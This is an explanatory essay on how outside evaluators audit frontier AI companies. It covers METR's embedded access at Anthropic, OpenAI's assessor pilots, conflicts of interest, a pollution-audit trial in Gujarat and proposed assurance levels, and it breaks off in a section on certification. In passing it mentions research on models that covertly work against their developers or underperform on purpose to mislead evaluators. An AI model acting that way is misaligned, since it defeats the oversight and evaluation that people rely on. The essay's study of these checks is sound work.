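Auditors who can read internal documents can check whether a company's public account matches its private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but short of a doubling. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed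 this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to a doubling Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

The difference affected the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

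Auditors with deep access may still not get a clear answer. The reviewers were also conducting a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to interpret it.

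Documents contain only what someone decided to write down. An auditor can learn from staff what the documents omit and which questions to ask next. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots." Internal messages can reveal even more, because employees write them for each other and not for an auditor. They may show when someone first noticed a problem and what colleagues did about it.

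### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic admitted six METR employees to its offices and gave them what it calls employee-like access. They have company hardware, workspace, and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR had some experience of working this way from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when it read thousands of logs on company-supplied laptops.

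Anthropic has defined METR's access as "roughly equal" to that of its own risk teams. This is more practical than a list of permitted materials, which would cover only what the two sides thought of beforehand. If METR's staff find a reference to an unfamiliar test, they can follow it up as a member of the risk team would. However, METR presumably can't see anything that Anthropic keeps from its risk teams, and "roughly equal" leaves some room for exceptions.

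Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. The terms are specific to METR, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. By 15 December, Anthropic hopes to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access.

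### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI began with a September statement of principles by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The statement invites outsiders to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case during training, during internal use and after release. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI proposes "grey box" access, which usually means a limited view of a system's inner workings.

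On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo and Transluce published more about their own agreements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and some researchers |
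| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

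Some of this access is very deep. Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which are close to the log of developer decisions Apollo asked for in July. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will examine the internals of models, although its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is the hardest of the four to call an audit.

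Access is mostly limited in breadth. Each organisation has a particular subject and sees the material relevant to it. OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests for more, but Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights don't guarantee access, but they make it harder for OpenAI to refuse without a good reason.

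Contact with staff is more restricted. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches its team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it offers the most direct comparison. At Anthropic, its staff can use tools, read documents and talk to people much as an employee working on risk would. In the first phase at OpenAI, they can search one training run in detail. If a manager had ignored an engineer's warning about a different model, METR would have a reasonable chance of hearing about it at Anthropic, but at OpenAI the material it has permission to examine might contain no record of it.

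### The charge that OpenAI broke its promise

In September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR reported in November that many AI safety researchers thought the new programme fell far short of this. Von Arx asked readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of assessors and noted that the company had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord calls for less.

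OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns so the industry can establish best practices. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

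Ahmad's description seems accurate, but it doesn't answer the complaint. An assessor can have deep access to a few sensitive things and still see much less than an employee does. Transluce makes the same distinction about its own pilot. The lack of standards is a sensible reason to start small, but Altman didn't make the promise conditional on standards, and Anthropic had managed without them a month earlier. OpenAI's better defence is that it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, although they haven't settled the details.

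The assessors had reasons to accept less than they wanted. On 30 September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access. Less than seven weeks later, Apollo agreed to work under what it calls "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly how those rules limited its work. Four months of partial access will teach Apollo things about training that it could not learn from outside. The risk is that other companies will treat OpenAI's terms as the normal meaning of "embedded".

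### Whether staff will talk

An auditor who is allowed to speak to employees still depends on them being frank. On 9 October 2026, a little over a month before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

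The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the investigation's evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that lets auditors in needs its staff to follow rules about what they share. But if the remaining employees think they could lose their jobs over a badly judged conversation with an evaluator, many will tell auditors as little as possible, whatever OpenAI intended.

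An approved list could help a little, because the people on it know they have permission to talk. But it discourages everyone else, because an employee who isn't on the list can't raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. The employees with the most uncomfortable information may be the least willing to accept that. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the pilots unacceptable. Anthropic's encouragement to share is a better starting point, but it isn't a guarantee against retaliation either.

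### Protecting secrets without shutting auditors out

Companies limit auditors' access to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets, which are much the same reasons they publish so little. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Google went further while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, according to Casper and colleagues, who call its claim that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code unsubstantiated.

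How well a company can protect a secret from leaking through an auditor depends on the secret's size. Apollo Research distinguishes material that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of chains of thought, from secrets that fit into a sentence or two, such as a new training method. A company can protect bulk material by making auditors work on its own machines and limiting how much data can leave them. These measures don't protect a short secret, because an auditor can remember it after reading it, so companies usually rely on non-disclosure agreements.

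Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deep access while the model stays on the company's servers. Auditors could use a special interface to run white-box tests remotely without copying the weights. They could also develop a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. The interface would be difficult to design, because some results that look harmless could allow an auditor to reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the company object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate.

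A simpler solution is a secure room at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors can work more flexibly than remote ones, and the company can control what they take out. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. They are less sure that a company could get auditors to follow its rules as reliably as employees do without the backing of some outside law.

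Both companies already use versions of this remedy. METR works on Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI gives its assessors devices and workspace on site. This weakens the security argument for withholding models or training data from assessors who are already on site. OpenAI still has a reasonable security case for keeping them out of Slack as a whole, because a single message might describe a valuable method. The case against letting them search only the messages about a particular incident is much weaker, because that would expose far less.

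Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions private, because a test loses its value if the developer can prepare for it. Keeping them private is harder when evaluators work on the company's machines. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that a secure system for remote evaluations must protect the evaluators as well as the developer's model and data.

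Apollo suggests starting with limited access to the most sensitive material. A company could share only the training data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or let auditors practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. Either would help auditors develop methods that hardly anyone outside the companies has been able to try. However, an old run is a poor substitute for the current one when auditors need to judge whether the model now in training is safe.

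## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor who sees everything may still have reasons to go easy on the company. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about the field's independence when Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Money is the obvious worry, but an auditor can also depend on a company in several other ways, which remain even if the auditor declines payment.

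### How dependence can bend an honest report

An auditor paid by the client can favour it without lying, because audits involve dozens of small judgements, such as whether an odd result deserves another week's work or whether to call a weakness "serious". If each one goes slightly the client's way, the report will be too favourable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites two studies of credit ratings. One found that an agency's internal team for monitoring ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business. The other found that the ratings of an agency paid by debt issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency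 plausibly had more business at stake.

A company's choice of auditor can skew audit results even if no auditor feels pressure to change its judgment. Suppose ten honest audit firms differ in how strict they are. A company that hires the most lenient one gets an honest but lenient report. If other companies do the same, the strict firms lose work and eventually leave the market.

Nonprofits that refuse fees still depend on companies for continued access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, but it can do so only if the companies agree each time. An evaluator in this position might soften a sentence to protect its future access, and might sincerely believe that keeping access does more good than harsher wording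 would.

An evaluator may accept an explanation from a friend or former colleague that they would question from a stranger. This is hard to avoid in a small field. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR competes with frontier AI companies to hire the people it needs. The people best able to follow a company's arguments are therefore quite likely to know the people who made them.

An audit firm may also be a customer, supplier or possible acquisition of the company it audits, so a harsh report could lose it money elsewhere in its business. Finally, a company that controls the scope of an audit can limit it to questions that don't matter much, even if someone else pays the auditor and the auditor is free to report whatever it finds.

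### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that who appoints and pays auditors changes what they report comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

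The scheme's rules included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. The industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

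The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a system that differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
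3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Back-checks at these plants showed that 29% of the auditors' reports put a reading within the limit when it was actually above it. At plants in the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%.

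Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two systems and found that the same firms reported truthfully more often when the plant hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from the reform attracting more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

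The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because the plants in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but they argue that the other changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could still take bribes. Even with back-checks, auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment, in turn, doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The trial therefore doesn't prove that either a central fund or random assignment would be enough by itself for AI.

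### How far the result carries over

The finding most likely to apply to AI auditing is that the same firm reports differently depending on who hired it, though the size of the effect probably won't carry over. Gujarat's auditors competed on price, and a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. METR and Apollo Research need a reputation for finding problems, and nobody has shown that any AI evaluator claims to have run tests it skipped.

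Back-checks would be easier in AI in one way and harder in most others. A second team could repeat a test almost exactly, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, while a chimney's emissions vary from day to day. But the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot as the auditors, against a legal limit. An AI evaluator's most important conclusion may be that a risk is "low", and a second team's disagreement would not prove that conclusion wrong. The second team would also need the company's permission to access the model.

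Randomly assigning auditors to AI companies would be difficult because there are so few auditors and they do different kinds of work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, all offering much the same service. A lottery between METR and Goodfire might well assign Goodfire, which specializes in the internals of models, to review a company's risk report. The trial's effect on pollution is the hardest result to match with a similar change in AI companies' behavior, because the plants were responding to a regulator that could shut them down, and the companies that signed the White House accord face no comparable penalty.

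### Other ways to appoint and pay

Having the company hire its auditor is appealing largely because it is quick and requires no new institution. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but restrict their relationship with the company. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between the industry and audit work would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Changing when the fee is paid can help a little. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold payment over a disappointing rating, though the client can still go to another agency next time.

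A third body could appoint the auditor, pay it, or do both. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation and found that their designs varied widely. It concluded that audits were unlikely to make the makers of algorithms accountable without sustained work on how auditing institutions operate. For frontier AI, companies could pay a levy into a fund that an independent body would use to hire evaluators. The industry would still supply the money, but no company could use it to reward or punish its own auditor. Companies would, however, have a reason to lobby the independent body. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors by lottery, so the companies being audited there had nobody to lobby.

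Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't need a company's fees, but they do depend on politicians, who may want their country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and they warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and capacity. A government evaluator also needs the company's consent to see anything confidential, unless a law gives it a right of access.

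Researchers can also test a public model without an invitation. The company doesn't choose or pay them, but it can close their accounts or threaten to sue, because its terms of service may forbid the attacks that a safety test requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. An independent body, such as a university, could decide who qualifies for account protection so that the company can't favour friendly researchers. Brundage and colleagues also support targeted safe harbours, provided that the people protected follow established good practice and the rules don't create a gap in liability.

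Researchers with this protection would be the hardest auditors to dismiss, but they would see no more than a customer does, so they can't replace someone inside the company. They could still do part of what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat by testing whether an embedded evaluator's account of a public model is accurate.

### Accenture, Goodfire and Transluce

In October 2026, Anthropic said that evaluators need, among other things, to be independent, which means not holding equity in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had chosen an evaluator that doesn't clearly meet this standard.

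Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead efforts to find weaknesses in Anthropic's models by attacking them, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources and is paying because neither exists yet. Stanciuc also reported that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

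Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but Faculty may come to depend on them. Enron's fees were a small part of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet they mattered enormously to the office that did the audit. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. If it found that Anthropic's models were unsafe, it would have to explain to clients why it had recommended them, and to its own programmers why they were using one. As a heavy user, Accenture has a good reason to want faults found, but it might prefer to hear about them privately. The public should therefore give a favourable finding from Accenture less weight than the same finding from an auditor with no such business.

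Goodfire's position at OpenAI is different. According to Mowshowitz, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, or at least think the company can do more without an owner. But OpenAI might bid again, which gives Goodfire an unusual reason to impress it. This matters more if OpenAI later presents Goodfire's work as an audit than if Goodfire acts mainly as a consultant to OpenAI's researchers, as the announced terms suggest.

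Transluce takes no payment for the OpenAI pilot, so any pressure on it is more likely to come from OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff. According to Transluce, OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable for a company sharing confidential files, but they are broad enough for OpenAI to exclude a researcher who has criticised it in public, if it decided that this person was a confidentiality risk. Transluce has promised to report refused requests for access, and it would be useful to extend that promise to rejected staff while protecting their privacy.

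The timing of Transluce's work may put more pressure on it than the screening does. Transluce will probably be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the terms of the fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Signing a binding agreement on the fuller assessment before the first report is finished would remove most of this problem, and OpenAI would give up little by doing so.

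Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to describe the conditions it worked under. A common format should make it easier to compare evaluators' terms, which is difficult while every company negotiates its own contracts. Evaluators helped write the standard, and METR mentions its contribution on its *Careers* page. The standard gives evaluators a shared minimum to point to when a company offers less, and if they all insist on the same terms, it's harder for a company to use competition between them to get weaker ones. But documenting conditions under AEF-1 is a form of disclosure, and doesn't give Transluce a right to stay at OpenAI or to choose its own staff.

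### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. He named METR as an example and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Four days later, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No," objecting to METR's size, finances, lack of power and ties to Anthropic.

Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands.

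The first part of the financial argument is that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. The second part concerns Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of nonprofit work on AI whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and METR's recent income includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had also funded. Gyges suspects that the people involved expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

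Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also looked at these networks, and reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such ties could bias a finding in either direction. Shared friends and funders might make METR lenient with Anthropic, while a shared fear of AI might make it quick to see danger.

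The last difference is power, since Anthropic can tell METR to leave, while a bank can't opt out of government supervision. Gyges calls the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, meant to sabotage real regulation. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, because Amodei cited banking as a precedent for supervisors working alongside employees and didn't claim that METR would have a regulator's powers. But the comparison is still misleading if readers take it to be about authority.

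The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets nearly all its money from fees on those banks, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes what an examiner wrote. By this measure, METR's refusal to take cash matters less than who can end its work.

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the remaining ones in its reports. It also tells potential donors that it rejects donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule closes an obvious route for influence, though as worded it covers a company's employees and not its investors. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it doesn't remove conflicts such as friendships.

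The free tokens seem a smaller problem than Gyges suggests, at least for METR's work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR mostly used them there to analyse data, which is similar to an accountant using a desk and a printer at the client's office. But METR also uses tokens from AI companies for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy.

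Gyges has a stronger case on staffing. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks, and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, which was enough to investigate one question in depth but far too little to monitor the company. The six people METR has since placed at Anthropic will help, but they can't follow everything either.

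How METR used its access is the best reply to Gyges. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator anxious to please its host would probably have left out at least one of these, so the ties Gyges describes haven't made METR simply repeat the company's conclusions. But METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so the disagreement did Anthropic little harm, and one case can't show what METR would do if an honest report threatened a major release.

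Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct the comparison with regulators. At least one person at METR has tried to lower expectations. Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because the science of measuring these risks is so young.

Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but doing so would hurt its reputation, because Amodei has publicly promised evaluators a lasting place and METR's departure after a critical report would be news. A quieter retreat, such as letting METR's role shrink while Accenture's grew, would do less damage. METR can inform the public about Anthropic, and has done so, but Gyges is right that it can't stop the company from doing anything.

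Replacing METR with people with no ties to the industry might not help, because few of them could do the work. It would be easier to protect METR from dismissal. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to release a proposal on government support for evaluators, covering their funding, independence and access. Public money would let METR grow without relying on donors close to Anthropic. But Anthropic could still ask METR's staff to leave unless a law also gave them a right to be in the building.

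## What auditors judge against, and whether a company can fail

Even an auditor whom companies cannot dismiss needs a standard to judge them against. Accountants have accounting rules, and Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted audit criteria for frontier AI. They added that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally only require a company to have some kind of safety policy.

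Supporters of audits have proposed four roles for an auditor, and whether a company can fail depends on which one it hires the auditor for. The auditor can verify the company's claims and state how confident it is in them, check whether the company keeps its own promises, certify a product against a fixed list of requirements, or investigate and publish the evidence without a verdict.

### Verification at four levels of confidence

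Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Where those offer too little guidance, auditors would use criteria that experts have developed. Auditors would also choose their own measures and decide what counts as success or failure, so that they don't just confirm tests the company picked. The paper suggests that auditors register their questions and criteria in advance, as scientists do for some experiments, to keep them from changing the criteria after seeing the results.

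The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how thoroughly an auditor investigated, not how safe the company is. An auditor could therefore report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An audit at AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, reads its chain of thought and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company also supplies some internal documents and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. Much of the conclusion still relies on what the company says, for instance about how it trained the model. The auditor can catch a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and its supporting documents. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they can't detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede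 that some other professions would not call this an audit.

At AAL-2, or moderate assurance, the auditor looks beyond a single system to the company's wider practices and relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets a partial view of the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company used its computing power, and it interviews staff in several departments. It re-runs some of the company's own tests, looks for models that underperform on purpose, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This can expose cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. The auditor still has to assume that what it didn't sample resembles what it did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

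AAL-3, or high assurance, opens the whole company to inspection for several years. Auditors have white-box access to every model, may examine any decision, and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. The certification lapses automatically if something important changes. Funding must come from someone other than the company. Auditors at this level should detect most concealment, including a large training run that the company never disclosed. Even so, the paper says that a reader who thinks the company would cheat whenever it could shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

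AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant for that reader. Several independently selected teams work continuously, make unannounced inspections and use logs that reveal tampering. They offer bounties to people who report hidden computing power, and destroy samples of hardware to check for alterations. AAL-4 is modeled on arms control verification, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need something like it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

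| Level | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

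Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. For the developers of the most advanced models, they think AAL-2 should follow soon. METR's access at Anthropic since October looks nearer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. However, Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to be accredited, and they recommend creating the accreditation programme.

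Higher AALs are needed because an auditor can be right about what it examined and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens. The company's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal tool with broader permissions isn't. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. And the company may protect its customer interface carefully but its model weights badly. An auditor at AAL-1 can rule out only some of these errors.

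The levels do not supply the missing standard, because an auditor could be highly confident that a company follows its industry's best practice even if that practice is poor. It may also be hard for the public to see a company fail. Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable conclusions as examples, because they expect auditors and companies to work together and companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. Fixing problems first is good for safety, but readers may not be able to tell whether a company passed at once or after months of repairs. Brundage and colleagues are stricter about companies that refuse access without a good reason. They think auditors should then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide.

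### Compliance with the company's own framework

Homewood and colleagues propose a compliance review that avoids the problem of missing standards by using the company's own safety framework. The reviewer lists the framework's commitments and then has to decide how to grade them. The proposal describes three methods.

The cheapest way to audit a company is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, using either pass/fail grades or a scale that includes "partially compliant". Outsiders can easily match the grades to the published framework, but two reviewers may interpret the same commitment differently.

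A second method translates the commitments into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. In the paper's example, a company's promise to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model becomes five yes-or-no questions: whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, has a procedure for escalating incidents, has a procedure for sorting user feedback, reviews the threats every quarter, and holds a meeting about the safety case after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of such controls.

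The third method grades how mature the company's processes are, from one to five. For example, a company might promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level one, it makes few forecasts or none. At level three, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results. At level five, its forecasts consistently match the accuracy of the best forecasters. Companies often aim for level three, and a company that reaches its target counts as compliant.

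All three methods are weak in the same way because the company wrote the test. It can answer yes to all five questions about its safety case even if the safety case is wrong, because people can attend a meeting and notice nothing. The company, or a firm it pays, also chooses the controls. Vague wording also makes compliance easier. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic complies with that statement whether or not it asks anyone. Some companies also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so a rival's reckless release could make it easier for them to comply.

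Suppose an auditor judges two companies against their own promises. The first promised to test every model for help with biological weapons at least a month before release, but it ran one test a week late, so it fails. The second promised only to "consider appropriate testing" and held a short discussion about it, so it passes even though it was less careful. If customers and journalists treat the results as safety ratings, companies will have a reason to promise less in their next frameworks.

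Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking. They suggest replacing "may" with conditions that trigger a definite action. Reviewers could also report that a commitment is too vague to assess, and the paper suggests requiring them to list every commitment that needs sharper wording. Readers would learn more about a weak framework from that list than from a list of passes. Precise wording won't settle every case, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over an early warning threshold shows.

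Compliance reviews still have an advantage. A company can hardly complain that its own promises are an unfair standard, so a failure is difficult to explain away. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. A compliance review could therefore be quite valuable for a company with a demanding framework.

### Certification against a fixed list

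A certifier uses a list of requirements that the company did not write. The AICPA (the accountants' institute) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) jointly offer a certification that applies this method to AI. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

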